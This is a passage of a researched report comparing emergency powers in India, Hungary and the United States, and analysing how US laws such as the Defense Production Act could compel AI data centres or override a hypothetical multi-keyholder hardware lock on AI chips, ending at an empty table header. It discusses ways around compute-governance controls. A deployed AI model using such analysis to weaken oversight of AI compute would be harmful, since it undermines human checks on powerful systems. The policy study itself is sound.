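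On 28 April 1976 the Supreme Court ruled for the government by four votes to one. The majority held that Article 21 was the "sole repository" of the right to life and liberty against the state. Any petition for release was therefore an attempt to enforce Article 21, and the president had suspended its enforcement. As a result, no court could order a detainee's release while the Emergency lasted, even if the detention broke MISA or the official had acted out of malice. Chief Justice A.N. Ray thought the government's own four-monthly reviews were a sufficient safeguard.

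Justice H.R. Khanna wrote in dissent that even without Article 21 the state could not take away life or liberty without the authority of law, because otherwise "the distinction between a lawless society and one governed by laws" would lose its meaning. His reasoning is stronger than the majority's, because the president had suspended only a way of enforcing rights, and the majority treated this as permission for officials to ignore a statute that was still in force.

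Khanna was in line to become chief justice, but the government promoted his junior M.H. Beg, a member of the majority, and Khanna resigned, according to The Quint. In August 2017, 41 years after the detainees lost, a nine-judge bench formally overruled the decision. One opinion, quoted in The Hindu's *SC overrules Emergency-era habeas corpus verdict*, calls Khanna's dissent "the correct version of the law".

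### What the 44th Amendment repaired

The next government responded to the Emergency with the Parliament of India's *The Constitution (Forty-fourth Amendment)* (1978), most of which took effect in June 1979. The amendment's main changes to emergency powers can be compared with what happened in 1975.

| Change | What it would have blocked in 1975 | What it would have left open |
|---|---|---|
| "Armed rebellion" replaces "internal disturbance" | The stated ground for the June proclamation, because strikes and marches are not an armed rebellion | An emergency based on war or external aggression, like the one in force since 1971 |
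| The president needs the cabinet's decision in writing before he signs | The signature at 11.30 p.m. on the prime minister's letter alone | The same proclamation after the cabinet met at 6 a.m. |
| Both houses must approve within a month | Nothing, since they approved within 28 days | The whole sequence |
| Approval needs a majority of all members and two-thirds of those voting | Probably nothing, since the 38th Amendment needed at least as large a majority and passed the same week | Approval while opposition members are in jail |
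| Approval lapses after six months unless both houses renew it by the same majority | Twenty-one months of emergency on a single approval | Repeated renewal by a loyal Parliament |
| The president cannot suspend the enforcement of Articles 20 and 21 | The order of 27 June as it applied to life and liberty, and with it the result in ADM Jabalpur | Preventive detention itself, and suspension of Articles 14 and 22 |
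| Article 19 gives way only in an emergency over war or external aggression | Suspending free speech because of unrest at home | Censorship under the 1971 emergency |

The written advice rule would have delayed Gandhi by only a few hours, but it may matter more than that suggests. By the time her ministers met at 6 a.m., the proclamation had been signed and opposition leaders had been arrested. A minister with doubts would have found it easier to object the evening before. We can't know whether any of them would have, and their near-unanimous support afterwards suggests they might not.

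Several of the new protections would have failed in June 1975 because the 1971 emergency was still in force. The requirement to renew an emergency every six months best addresses this problem. Under that rule, Parliament would have had to extend the 1971 proclamation at least six times by then, each time by a two-thirds vote, even though the war that prompted it had ended within a month. Gandhi might have had the votes, but her government would have had to defend the extension in public twice a year.

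Parliament also removed the 38th Amendment's bar on court review of proclamations but left in place the power to issue overlapping ones. The Lok Sabha can now end an emergency by a simple majority, and a tenth of its members can force a sitting within 14 days to consider doing so. Parliament restored the Lok Sabha's five-year term but kept its own power to extend that term during an emergency.

One reform, Section 3 of the 44th Amendment, never took effect. It would have limited preventive detention to two months unless a board led by a serving High Court judge found sufficient cause for more. An annotated copy of the act, Parliament of India's *Constitution (44th Amendment) Act, 1978* (1978), gives no commencement date for that section. Gandhi's government used detention without trial more heavily than any other power, and it remains the least reformed.

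No Indian government has proclaimed a national emergency since, so the new rules are untested. They also cover only one way of gaining exceptional power. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* argues that since 2014 Narendra Modi's government has weakened Indian democracy partly by using emergency powers over individual states and issuing frequent presidential orders, which together amount to undeclared rule by decree.

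### Why it ended in an election

The Lok Sabha elected in 1971 should have faced voters by March 1976. Parliament postponed the election twice, by a year each time, and nothing in the constitution prevented a third postponement. In January 1977 Gandhi called an election for March and released most of the opposition's leaders. Her reasons are still disputed, and she may have expected to win. The Congress party lost heavily to the Janata Party, a new alliance of her opponents, and she lost her own seat. The government revoked the June 1975 proclamation on 21 March and released the detainees it had held under section 16A.

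Germany also held an election under emergency rule, in March 1933, so the election alone does not distinguish the two cases. Hitler's police hunted Communist candidates during the campaign, and by July he had outlawed every party but his own. Gandhi had jailed her rivals but not abolished the main opposition parties, so once her rivals were free they could join forces, campaign and take office. She also accepted the result. The 42nd Amendment had weakened the courts, and the government could make law by ordinance while Parliament was not sitting, as it did several times to tighten MISA. But an ordinance lapsed unless Parliament turned it into an act, and it could not change the constitution. The Enabling Act let Hitler's cabinet make laws that needed no parliamentary approval and could depart from the constitution. In India, a new majority in Parliament could undo what the previous one had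 done.

Efforts to hold anyone responsible were less successful. The Shah Commission produced three reports in 1978, totalling 525 pages according to Countercurrents' *Shah Commission Report* (2015). The Janata government fell in 1979, and Gandhi returned to power in January 1980. According to a note published with the commission's final report, the Supreme Court then found that the special courts for trying the cases had no proper legal basis, so the trials never took place. Several officials the commission had blamed went on to successful careers.

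## How did Hungary's 2020 enabling act lead to years of rule by decree?

On 11 March 2020 the Hungarian government responded to COVID-19 by declaring a "state of danger", a constitutional emergency that lets it override statutes by decree. Apart from a gap of less than five months in 2020, Hungary remained in one state of danger or another until 13 May 2026. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party and its small Christian Democrat ally held two-thirds of the seats in Parliament for almost all of that time. Orbán therefore did not have to get around a deadlocked legislature, as Weimar's chancellors did, and he did not jail the opposition, as Indira Gandhi had. The enabling act that made the emergency notorious was in force for only 79 days. Rule by decree outlasted it because Parliament kept granting new authority and, when the epidemic faded, changed the constitution to allow an emergency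 over a war in a neighbouring country.

### How the Act disposed of the fifteen-day limit

In 2020, Hungary's constitution, the Fundamental Law of 2011, provided for six kinds of emergency. The government could declare one of these, a state of danger, on its own in the event of "a natural disaster or industrial accident endangering life and property". It could then issue decrees that suspended or departed from statutes, but each decree lapsed after fifteen days unless Parliament authorised the government to extend it. On paper, this was a stronger check than the Reichstag had, because a decree lapsed unless a majority supported it.

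Hungary's National Assembly gave up this advantage on 30 March 2020, when it passed *Act XII of 2020 on the containment of coronavirus* (2020). Section 3 authorised the government to extend its emergency decrees, including ones not yet written, until the state of danger ended. It also confirmed the decrees issued since 11 March. One reason given in the preamble was that the Assembly "might be unable to hold sittings" during the epidemic.

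Section 2 allowed the government to suspend statutes by decree, depart from them or take "other extraordinary measures" to protect lives, health, property and rights, and to keep the economy stable. It could use these powers only against the epidemic and its harmful effects, and only as far as necessary and proportionate. Section 6 cancelled by-elections and referendums until the emergency ended.

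The Act had no end date. The authority in section 3 lasted as long as the state of danger, and the rules at the time let the government decide how long that was. Section 8 left Parliament to repeal the Act once the state of danger had ended. Parliament could withdraw its authorisation sooner, but only by holding a vote, whereas under the fifteen-day rule it could stop a decree by doing nothing. The expiring chip licences described earlier could fail in the same way if a keyholder signed a year's renewals in one evening, because the keyholder would then have no veto until those renewals ran out.

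### Did the constitution allow the declaration?

The constitutional clause mentioned natural disasters and industrial accidents but not epidemics. In *From Constitutional Risk Management to Constitutional Risk Management (Emergency Law Misuse)*, the legal scholars Gárdos-Orosz and Burján (2025) therefore call the declaration "formally unconstitutional", even though Parliament approved it. They think the Act was unconstitutional too, because it let the government bypass the fifteen-day rule.

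An epidemic is arguably a kind of natural disaster. The declaration cited a "human epidemic endangering life and property", and its last four words come from the clause, but there they only describe which disasters and accidents count. Another legal scholar, Horváth (2026), in *Government by Decree*, treats the state of danger as the emergency that applied to the pandemic and criticizes only what came later. Since November 2022 the clause has covered any "serious incident endangering life and property", with natural disasters and industrial accidents as examples. That wording plainly includes an epidemic, and the need for it suggests that it was doubtful at best whether the old text did.

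The objection would have been hard to act on in March 2020. The epidemic was real, and many other countries were declaring emergencies. The government's two-thirds majority could also have amended the constitution to fix the flaw. An official who refused to carry out a decree on this ground would probably have had a respectable legal argument but very little public sympathy.

### From the epidemic to the war

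The government ended the first state of danger on 18 June 2020, which seemed to answer critics who had compared the Act with the German Enabling Act of 1933. But Parliament had also passed a 410-article transitional law, known as Lex COVID, which amended dozens of statutes and moved some emergency rules into ordinary law. Parliament also changed the health care law so that the government could declare an "epidemic alert" over any event that endangered people's health or the running of health services. According to Gárdos-Orosz and Burján, an alert allowed many of the measures available in a state of danger, but it did not allow restrictions on fundamental rights beyond those the constitution normally permits.

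The government declared a new state of danger in early November 2020, during the second wave of infections. By early 2022 it had lifted most of the health restrictions but kept the emergency in force. In the three months after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February, the government issued 44 emergency decrees formally based on the pandemic. Horváth finds that at least two-thirds of them clearly dealt with the war, for example by housing refugees or capping fuel prices. He does not dispute that the measures were legitimate, but he objects that the government used powers Parliament had granted for a different purpose.

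On 24 May 2022 Parliament amended the constitution to allow a state of danger over an armed conflict or humanitarian catastrophe in a neighbouring country. The government declared one the same day. It let the pandemic emergency run alongside the new one until the end of May. It also carried 37 pandemic decrees over into the wartime emergency, with a decree under which any reference in them to the pandemic emergency would also mean the wartime one.

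Further constitutional changes took effect that November. A declaration now lasted 30 days, and Parliament could authorise extensions of up to 180 days each, with no limit on their number. Telex's *Hungarian Parliament extends state of danger until next May* (2025) reports that the last extension passed by 127 votes to 56 in October 2025 and that extensions needed a two-thirds majority. India's 1978 reform depends on nearly the same safeguard, but in Hungary it never stopped an extension.

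Horváth compared three successive laws that authorised extensions and found the wording almost identical. The stated reason in each was that the war and its consequences in Hungary "have not changed in the recent period". None included an explanation of why ordinary legislation was not enough after two or three years. Poland and the Baltic states, which the war affected more directly, declared no such emergency.

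### What more than a thousand decrees did

Horváth examined all 3,160 government decrees issued between 11 March 2020 and the end of 2024. The government issued 1,081 of them under its emergency powers, and 455 of those overrode existing statutes, affecting 224 different acts. The government overrode the Electricity Act most often, 37 times, followed by laws on public finance and economic stability. Health laws ranked much lower.

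He identified at least a hundred emergency decrees, about 9 per cent of the total, with no discernible link to the pandemic or the war. He considered it unmanageable to review the full content of more than a thousand decrees, so his figure does not show that the rest were justified. His examples vary a good deal in importance.

| Date | Emergency cited | What the decree did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Pandemic | Created a special economic zone in Göd, a town whose council opposed a large Samsung investment |
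| December 2020 | Pandemic | In effect allowed people to burn garden waste, by letting local councils regulate household smoke |
| February 2022 | Pandemic | Restricted teachers' right to strike |
| January 2023 | War | Blocked the liberalisation of taxi fares in Budapest |
| April 2023 | War | Let authorities hold public hearings without the public in the room |
| May 2023 | War | Cut value added tax on hop-on hop-off sightseeing buses from 27 to 5 per cent |

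The decrees on Göd, the teachers and the public hearings did more damage than the one on sightseeing buses, because they weakened people who were opposing the government at the time. Residents of several towns had been using public hearings to object to planned battery factories. The Göd decree also shows how little the Act's purpose limit restrained the government. Section 2 allowed decrees to keep the economy stable, and the Göd decree cited the epidemic's economic effects and the protection of 1,500 jobs. The government also took control of a private company by decree in 2020.

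People affected by a decree could seldom find out why the government thought it necessary. A ministerial rule lets the government leave its reasons for emergency decrees unpublished, and Horváth found published reasons for only ten of the 1,081. In its reasons for limiting teachers' strikes, the government began by attacking left-wing trade unions and never explained how the limit would help against the virus.

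Some of Horváth's figures favour the government. Emergency decrees made up more than half of all government decrees in the first wave of the pandemic, rose again after the invasion of Ukraine, and fell to less than a fifth in the last nine months of 2024. Their use followed the severity of the crises fairly closely, and Horváth says it would be an overstatement to say Hungary is governed entirely by decree. However, the decline is smaller than it looks because earlier decrees stayed in force. For example, a December 2022 decree set out lasting exceptions to the Electricity Act, and when the government later amended that decree, the change no longer appeared in his count of overridden statutes.

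The emergency also helped the government in elections. András Kristóf Kádár, co-chair of the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights organisation, gave Telex two examples from the 2022 campaign. One decree lifted tax confidentiality so that the prime minister could write to parents who had received income tax refunds. The government also banned local referendums because of the pandemic but let its own national referendum on child protection go ahead.

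### Could Parliament have stopped it?

In 2020, the government answered its critics by saying that the Act let Parliament withdraw the authorisation at any time. This was true, and Parliament kept sitting, with opposition members free to attend and speak. Later, a junior justice minister told Parliament that the government was responsible for deciding whether an emergency existed, while Parliament provided political oversight and the Constitutional Court legal oversight.

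Oversight by Parliament and oversight by the Constitutional Court both depended on Fidesz. A simple majority in Parliament can repeal an emergency decree. But if the governing parties hold 133 of the 199 seats, the minimum for a two-thirds majority, the 66 opposition members need 34 defectors to repeal one. Gárdos-Orosz and Burján call Parliament's power to revoke the authorisation symbolic and say Parliament never examined whether any emergency decree was necessary or proportionate. The same governing majority had elected all the Constitutional Court's judges, and Horváth describes the court as consistently restrained in reviewing emergency measures.

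Parliament kept sitting throughout the first wave, which also weakens the case for the Act. Members could have voted every fifteen days on extending the decrees. Regular votes might not have changed the outcome, given the government's majority, but the government would have had to defend particular decrees in public while they were still new.

Fidesz eventually tightened the rules. From January 2026, a decree could override a statute only if Parliament had authorised it by a two-thirds majority for a fixed period (Hetzmann, 2025, *Hungary prepares to implement constitutional amendments limiting emergency powers*). On 3 February the government used a decree to end pending court cases about the "solidarity contribution", a payment that local councils must make to the state. Budapest's council, one of the litigants, could no longer get a judgment. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Same Old,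 Same Old* (2026) concludes that the new safeguard was "largely illusory" while one side held two-thirds of the seats.

The Constitutional Court (Alkotmánybíróság) retroactively annulled parts of a decree of that date, apparently the same one, in *2/2026. (V. 12.) AB határozat* (2026). The National Judicial Council, which represents judges, had brought the challenge. The ruling came 98 days after the decree, when Fidesz had already lost an election and the state of danger had one day left.

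### The 2026 election and the position now

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe had urged Hungary to end the state of danger well before the next election, but the Hungarian parliament extended it until a month after it. Kádár warned that the government could use decrees to change electoral rules or restrict public gatherings, though he did not expect drastic steps.

*Hungary* (Wahl, 2026) reports that Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats on 12 April 2026, on a turnout of 79 per cent, and that Orbán conceded. Voters had removed a government that still held emergency powers, as in India in 1977. The comparisons with Hitler's Enabling Act look overdrawn in this respect, since Hungary's opposition could still compete and win. But the emergency may have helped Fidesz in 2022, and a town council or trade union that lost a dispute by decree could wait as long as six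 years for a change of government.

Magyar asked the outgoing government to extend the emergency to 31 May so that his own government would have time to change the relevant laws, Daily News Hungary reports. When that did not happen, the new Parliament used its first sitting, on 9 May, to turn a set of emergency decrees into statute. The bill skipped the standard procedure and passed by 190 votes to 6, according to XpatLoop's *State of Emergency in Hungary Continues* (2026). The resulting Act XIV of 2026 fills about 45 pages of the official gazette, Magyar Közlöny (2026). It preserved a payment moratorium for farmers hit by frost and drought, for example. It also kept simplified administrative procedures and some rules on energy supply, according to DLA Piper's *Hungary* (2026). Some of the rules are temporary and others are now ordinary law.

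So much everyday regulation had come to depend on the emergency that even a government elected to end it could not simply let every decree lapse. One important difference between the new statute and the decrees is that members of Parliament voted on the statute and a later Parliament can amend it.

Magyar's government chose not to extend the state of danger, which expired on 13 May. "We are saying goodbye to rule by decree," Magyar wrote the next day, in a post quoted in European Pravda's *Hungary’s Magyar scraps state of emergency introduced by Orbán* (2026). During a severe heatwave in August, the government ordered public employees to work from home and kept freight trains off the tracks at peak hours. It lifted these measures once the weather cooled, according to Xinhua's *Hungary lifts emergency energy-saving measures as heat relents* (2026). On 19 November, EconoTimes' *Hungary Ends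 Emergency Rule as EU Flags Unfinished Reforms* (2026) still described emergency rule as over.

One older emergency, the "state of crisis caused by mass migration", is still in force in December 2026. Orbán's government introduced it in 2016 under an ordinary statute, so it never depended on the state of danger. It was due to lapse on 7 September, but Magyar's government extended it to 31 December. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) argues that the conditions that could justify it are absent.

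In July Parliament amended the constitution again, removing the president and restoring the Constitutional Court's full jurisdiction. Wahl's list of the main changes does not include the rules on the state of danger. A stronger court might resist a future emergency, which the old one did not do, but Tisza holds more than two-thirds of the seats and could renew a state of danger as easily as Fidesz did.

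## Which American emergency laws could reach AI compute?

The US Constitution has no general emergency clause like Germany's Article 48 or Hungary's state of danger. It allows the government to suspend habeas corpus during a rebellion or invasion, but a president who wants other exceptional powers normally needs a statute. Congress has passed many such statutes over the past century to deal with arms shortages, wartime communications, power failures and hostile foreign governments. The main ones predate AI compute, so courts would have to decide how far their wording applies to it. The Defense Production Act (DPA) gives a president the best chance of commanding a data centre, and its priority power does not require a declared emergency.

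| Law | Trigger | What it can compel, and from whom | Penalty for refusing | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act (1976) | The president declares a national emergency | Nothing by itself, but a declaration activates powers in other statutes | None of its own | Each emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act, or IEEPA (1977) | A declared emergency over a threat wholly or largely from abroad | People under US jurisdiction must freeze, or stop dealing in, property with a foreign interest | Up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for wilful violations | Lasts as long as the declared emergency |
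| DPA, Title I (1950) | The president considers an order necessary or appropriate for national defence | Companies and individuals must put government orders first, and the president may allocate materials, services and facilities | Up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine | 11 December 2026 |
| Communications Act, section 706 (1934) | For wire networks, a proclaimed war or threat of war | Owners must close communications facilities or give the government control | Usually up to a year in prison and a $1,000 fine | Six months after the war or threat ends, at the latest |
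| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) (1935) | War, or the energy secretary finds an electricity emergency | Power companies and grid operators must generate, deliver or connect electricity | Fines of up to $25,000 a day for breaking an order | None for the power itself |
| Selective Service Act, section 18 (1948) | The president finds that the armed forces need prompt delivery of goods | Producers must fill the order, or the government may take over the plant | Up to three years in prison and a $50,000 fine | None |
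| Industrial mobilisation section of Title 10 (from a 1916 law) | War, or imminent war | The same, for arms and military supplies | Up to three years in prison and a fine | None |

### What a declaration makes available

The National Emergencies Act sets out how a president activates emergency powers in more than a hundred other statutes. It does not define an emergency, so the president decides whether one exists. The president then signs and publishes a declaration, and must name the statutes he intends to use before anyone exercises emergency powers under them. The message in the seven-keyholder example cites only "national security". If that cluster were in the United States, the keyholders could fairly reply that the message identified no legal power.

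An American president can renew a national emergency every year by publishing a notice, without a vote like the one India's Parliament must now hold every six months to keep an emergency going. Presidents have renewed the emergency over Iran this way since 1979. Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

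Presidents activate IEEPA this way more often than any other statute, usually to impose sanctions. It lets them block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. This suits a stop order, such as one forbidding a cloud company to rent chips to a foreign developer. IEEPA is a poor basis for seizing a domestic cluster, because it allows confiscation only when the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and only of property belonging to foreigners whom the president holds responsible.

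### Cables, electricity and factories

Two of the other laws could affect a cluster through its connections to the outside world. Under section 706 of the Communications Act, a president who has proclaimed a war or a threat of war can close any facility for wire communication, or put a government department in charge of it and compensate the owner. This clearly covers the cables that link a data centre to its users, but probably not the chips, which mainly calculate rather than carry messages. However, the act's definition of wire communication includes equipment and services "incidental" to transmission, and a government lawyer would surely argue that this includes the chips.

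Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary act without the president, and without notice or a hearing, when he finds a shortage of electricity or a sudden rise in demand. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips can draw more than 100 megawatts, and an order sending that electricity elsewhere could stop the cluster without any keyholder's vote. However, the section does not mention disconnecting a chosen customer, and a data centre with its own generators could keep running for a while. An order to supply extra electricity would not unlock a cluster whose chips were waiting for keyholders' signatures.

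The two laws on taking over plants probably pose less of a threat to data centres than their wording suggests. They cover goods, and it is doubtful whether computation counts as an "article", a "material" or a military supply. A trained model might be more likely to qualify. The government must also place an order first, and may take possession only if the plant's operator refuses or fails to fill it. In a jointly controlled cluster, the owner might be willing to fill the order while three keyholders refuse, and neither law covers that situation.

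### How the Defense Production Act works

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950, less than three months into the Korean War. Three of its seven original titles survive. Title I lets the government compel companies, Title III lets it offer them loans, purchases and subsidies, and Title VII contains definitions and general rules.

Title I of the Defense Production Act applies to contracts and orders that the president "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The act defines national defence to include energy production, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Title I does not require a war or declared emergency, and the Pentagon uses it routinely in peacetime.

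In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) divides the act's compulsory powers into two groups. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was responding to a Pentagon threat to use the act against Anthropic. The first power, which he calls "queue-jumping", lets the government make a company fill government orders for things it already sells before serving other customers. This authority is well established and covers software and IT services. The second group lets the president make any capable person accept a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary or appropriate. These broader powers are largely untested. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who found that the government has barely used the allocation power since the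 Korean War.

The Commerce Department's regulations set out the procedure for most industrial goods and services. A priority order, or "rated order", must include a rating, a delivery date, an authorised signature and a statement that the recipient must follow the rules. The supplier normally has 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject it, depending on the rating. For emergency preparedness, the government can set a shorter deadline, but it must allow at least six hours if the hazard has occurred and twelve if it is only imminent. An American official following these regulations could not have given the seven keyholders a deadline of four hours and twenty minutes.

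Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, a supplier may also reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". It may also reject an order for something it makes or acquires only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for it in two years. An AI developer that had never rented out its training cluster could try this argument, but a cloud company could not.

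Allocation orders can go further than priority orders. Under the same regulations, the government can tell a company to reserve capacity, stop using a facility for one purpose or divert it to another. This covers both stop orders and unlock orders. The regulations reserve allocation for cases where priority orders would not secure enough supply or would cause severe and prolonged disruption. A president who wanted one particular cluster at short notice might struggle to show either, but the executive can change the regulation that sets this limit.

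### Punishment, protection and the lost power to requisition

Anyone who wilfully disobeys a Title I order faces up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. The government can also ask a court to order compliance, and defying that order risks punishment for contempt. The fine would mean little to a large AI company, but the prison term could matter a great deal to a keyholder such as a retired judge or the head of an audit firm.

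Section 707 gives unusually strong protection to people who obey a DPA order. It shields them from damages and penalties for acts that result from complying, even if a court later declares the order invalid. An injured customer therefore cannot recover damages from a keyholder who signs under an order that turns out to be unlawful, but a keyholder who refuses an order that turns out to be lawful may go to prison. Congress had good reason to protect a manufacturer that broke a civilian contract to supply the army, but the same rule removes much of a keyholder's incentive to question an order.

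The shield covers only orders issued under the act. A keyholder who signed in response to a message that cited "national security" but no statute would have trouble claiming the shield. Her lawyer would probably tell her to ask for the legal basis in writing before doing anything.

Title II of the original Defense Production Act (DPA) let the president requisition equipment, materials or the facilities needed to produce them if the need was immediate and all other means of obtaining them on fair terms had failed. The government had to compensate the owner. Title II expired in 1953 and Congress has not restored it, so the DPA no longer lets a president take ownership of a cluster. The government could still argue that an allocation order entitled it to all of a cluster's capacity for months, which would be worth nearly as much to it as ownership.

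### Is a keyholder's approval a service, a facility or neither?

Rozenshtein argues that the legality of an order depends on what the government demands. He first asks whether the DPA can compel a company to provide something it does not already make. Federal agencies such as the Department of Homeland Security have said it can. Baker thinks Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to grant this power, and the regulation on services "not performed" partly supports him. Rozenshtein adds that the Supreme Court is sceptical when the executive relies on ambiguous wording to claim vast powers, as in its recent ruling against emergency tariffs.

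Rozenshtein then asks whether a particular demand is for an existing product or a new one. A request to use an AI model ahead of other customers is for an existing product. A demand to retrain the model without its safety restrictions looks much more like a demand for a new one. The hard case is a demand for the same model without the company's contractual limits on its use. The government can say that only the terms of sale have changed, and the company can reply that it has never offered such a product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government in this case.

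The same distinction divides the seven keyholders. Suppose their cluster is in the United States and each receives a properly drafted DPA order. The company that owns the data centre already rents out computing capacity, so the government would be asking for an existing service and would probably win. The government could tell the AI developer to give up its place in the queue, which is also a fairly ordinary demand. If both companies and the regulator sign, the government still needs two of the other four keyholders.

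Four keyholders are harder to fit into the act: the auditor, the retired judge, the opposition nominee and the institute abroad. The auditor sells reviews, so the government could plausibly order it to review this request before any other client's work. An order to approve the request is different, because an honest audit firm does not sell favourable conclusions. The retired judge and the opposition nominee sell nothing. The act's priority power also excludes employment contracts, so the government could not simply draft them as staff and instruct them to sign.

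The government's best reply rests on the act's definitions. A "service" includes any effort needed for, or incidental to, the use of a critical technology item. A "facility" includes services that relate to the use of a building. Signing a licence takes some effort, and nobody can use the chips without the signature. On this reading, an approval could be a service or part of the facility.

The keyholders could answer that their job is to decide whether the cluster should run. If they must say yes, they are no longer deciding, so the government would be demanding something they do not provide, which is approval without judgement. They might also object on free speech grounds. Rozenshtein says it is unsettled whether forced retraining would compel a company to express values it rejects. A signature certifying that a keyholder agrees is a more direct statement than a model's training.

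No court has ruled on these questions, and no large cluster yet has keyholders of this kind. The keyholders' argument seems the stronger one when they sell nothing, because the act deals throughout with contracts, supplies and production. It is weaker for a company that charges a fee to process approvals, since that looks like a commercial service. A designer who wanted keyholders to be hard to compel might therefore avoid paying them per signature.

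The government might avoid having to compel the keyholders by ordering the data centre's owner to run the cluster without their approval. That would work with today's chips, but not with chips that needed five keyholders' signatures to run. Under the regulations, a supplier must not accept an order for a date it cannot meet, though it must offer the earliest date it can. A working hardware lock would therefore push the government towards compelling the keyholders themselves, which is where it has the least legal support.

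The weakness of the government's legal case may not help a keyholder much when an order arrives. Rozenshtein expects that a company facing a formal order would comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend it. That is sensible for a supplier of goods, because money can usually repair the loss. But a keyholder who signs under protest still unlocks the cluster, and a judge who later suspends the order cannot undo what the government has already computed. Rozenshtein also quotes Baker's remark that "the availability of potential authority" can be enough to get a result without using the law.

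### Keyholders abroad

The DPA does not bind a research institute in an allied country. The United States has agreements with some allies on prioritising each other's defence orders, but foreign companies generally take part voluntarily. The American government could ask the ally to compel the institute under its own law, which would bring a second government into the decision. The American government could also pressure the institute through any staff, accounts or offices it had in the United States.

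IEEPA would allow heavier pressure. After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, a president could freeze the institute's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. This would punish the institute for refusing but would not produce its signature, and it might backfire. If the sanctions also prevented the other keyholders from working with the institute, the cluster would still need five approvals but could get them from only six keyholders.

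Adding a foreign keyholder as protection against domestic orders could give the president a second statute to try, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). IEEPA lets the president "direct and compel" the use of property in which a foreign national has "any interest", and the Treasury interprets "interest" very broadly in its sanctions rules. A government lawyer could argue that a foreign institute's veto over the cluster is such an interest. The argument is a stretch because a right to withhold approval is not ownership, but foreign investors or customers could give it a firmer basis.

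### Did the act outlast September 2026?

Most of the DPA has an expiry date, which Congress keeps postponing. A one-sentence section of a stopgap funding law moved it from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate passed the measure by 90 votes to 6 in August and the House by 370 to 48 on 1 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and it became law the next day. In October, after the old date had passed, the president used the act by formally finding that shortfalls in energy production were a risk to national defence, according to *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (Jeyaretnam, 2026).

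Congress also extended the DPA a year earlier, in the stopgap law of November 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). That law came about six weeks after the DPA had been due to expire, so a short lapse is a realistic possibility.

If the Defense Production Act lapsed, its priority and allocation powers would end, but section 707, the liability shield, has no end date. The Commerce Department's rating system also relies on the Selective Service Act and the mobilisation section of Title 10, so the armed forces could still place compulsory orders for goods, though orders for computing services would have much less legal support.

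Unlike the fifteen-day limit on Hungarian decrees, the sunset applies to the president's authority as a whole rather than to particular orders. Members of Congress have to renew the entire act or let it lapse, usually by voting on a bill that also keeps the government open. A member who objected to one misuse of Title I would have to risk the supply of military equipment to stop it.

### What H.R. 7688 would change

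A longer-term replacement has been moving through Congress. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 7688, would rewrite parts of Title I. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, and it would extend the Defense Production Act to 30 September 2031.

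Under current law, the president may use Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. He does not have to declare an emergency. The bill would keep these conditions and also require him to use the power to address a national emergency he has declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. It would limit control of the civilian market to one year, with one extension of up to 180 days if the president reported to Congress that it was essential.

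The Congressional Research Service describes the new condition as applying to Title I in general, but the bill puts it only in the subsection on the civilian market. An order that required one data centre to serve the government first would still need no declaration. The civilian-market rule also mentions only "material". Chips are a material, but a president might argue that renting out computing time is a service and so falls outside the rule.

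Where the condition applies, a president could not ration AI chips without publicly declaring an emergency, with a date and a stated reason. Members of Congress could challenge the declaration, and a lawyer for a chip company could ask whether the rationing really addressed that emergency.

The condition would also make emergency declarations more useful to the president. At present, declaring a national emergency adds nothing to his power over the civilian supply of chips. Under the bill, a declaration would be one of three ways to obtain that power, and the only one that covers any kind of crisis. The National Emergencies Act lets him decide what counts as an emergency. He might not need a new declaration, since presidents have long renewed a 2015 emergency over cyberattacks from abroad, and a chip shortage during a hacking campaign could plausibly be connected to it. Hungary's government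 responded to a similar limit by keeping a declaration in force for years.

The bill's best-known change would restrict the president, and so would a smaller one, which deletes "or appropriate" from the main test so that the president would have to consider an order necessary. Other changes would give the government more power. The bill would raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000 and let agencies waive or revise "relevant regulations" to speed up the purchase of critical technologies. If AI compute counted as a critical technology, an agency might try to waive the rule that lets a company refuse to provide a service it does not perform. That waiver would remove one of the keyholders' clearest defences.

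The bill's sponsor, Warren Davidson, tried to attach it to the annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). On 22 July, the House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212, with a renewal of the DPA through 2031 (Defense Daily, *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*). The next day, *House passes NDAA with energy, minerals language* (Picon, 2026) reported that the defence bill faced resistance in the Senate, where Democrats were protesting against the war with Iran. As of mid-August, no senator had introduced a companion to H.R. 7688. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and the next Congress would have to start again.

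## Has the US government used or threatened these powers against AI companies?

The US government has used the DPA to make AI developers report on their work, and has threatened to use it to make Anthropic drop limits on its AI model, Claude. There is no public record of a DPA order forcing a company to hand over a model or a cluster. Emergency orders affected AI data centres in 2026, but they dealt with electricity.

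| Date | What happened | Status | What it required of AI companies |
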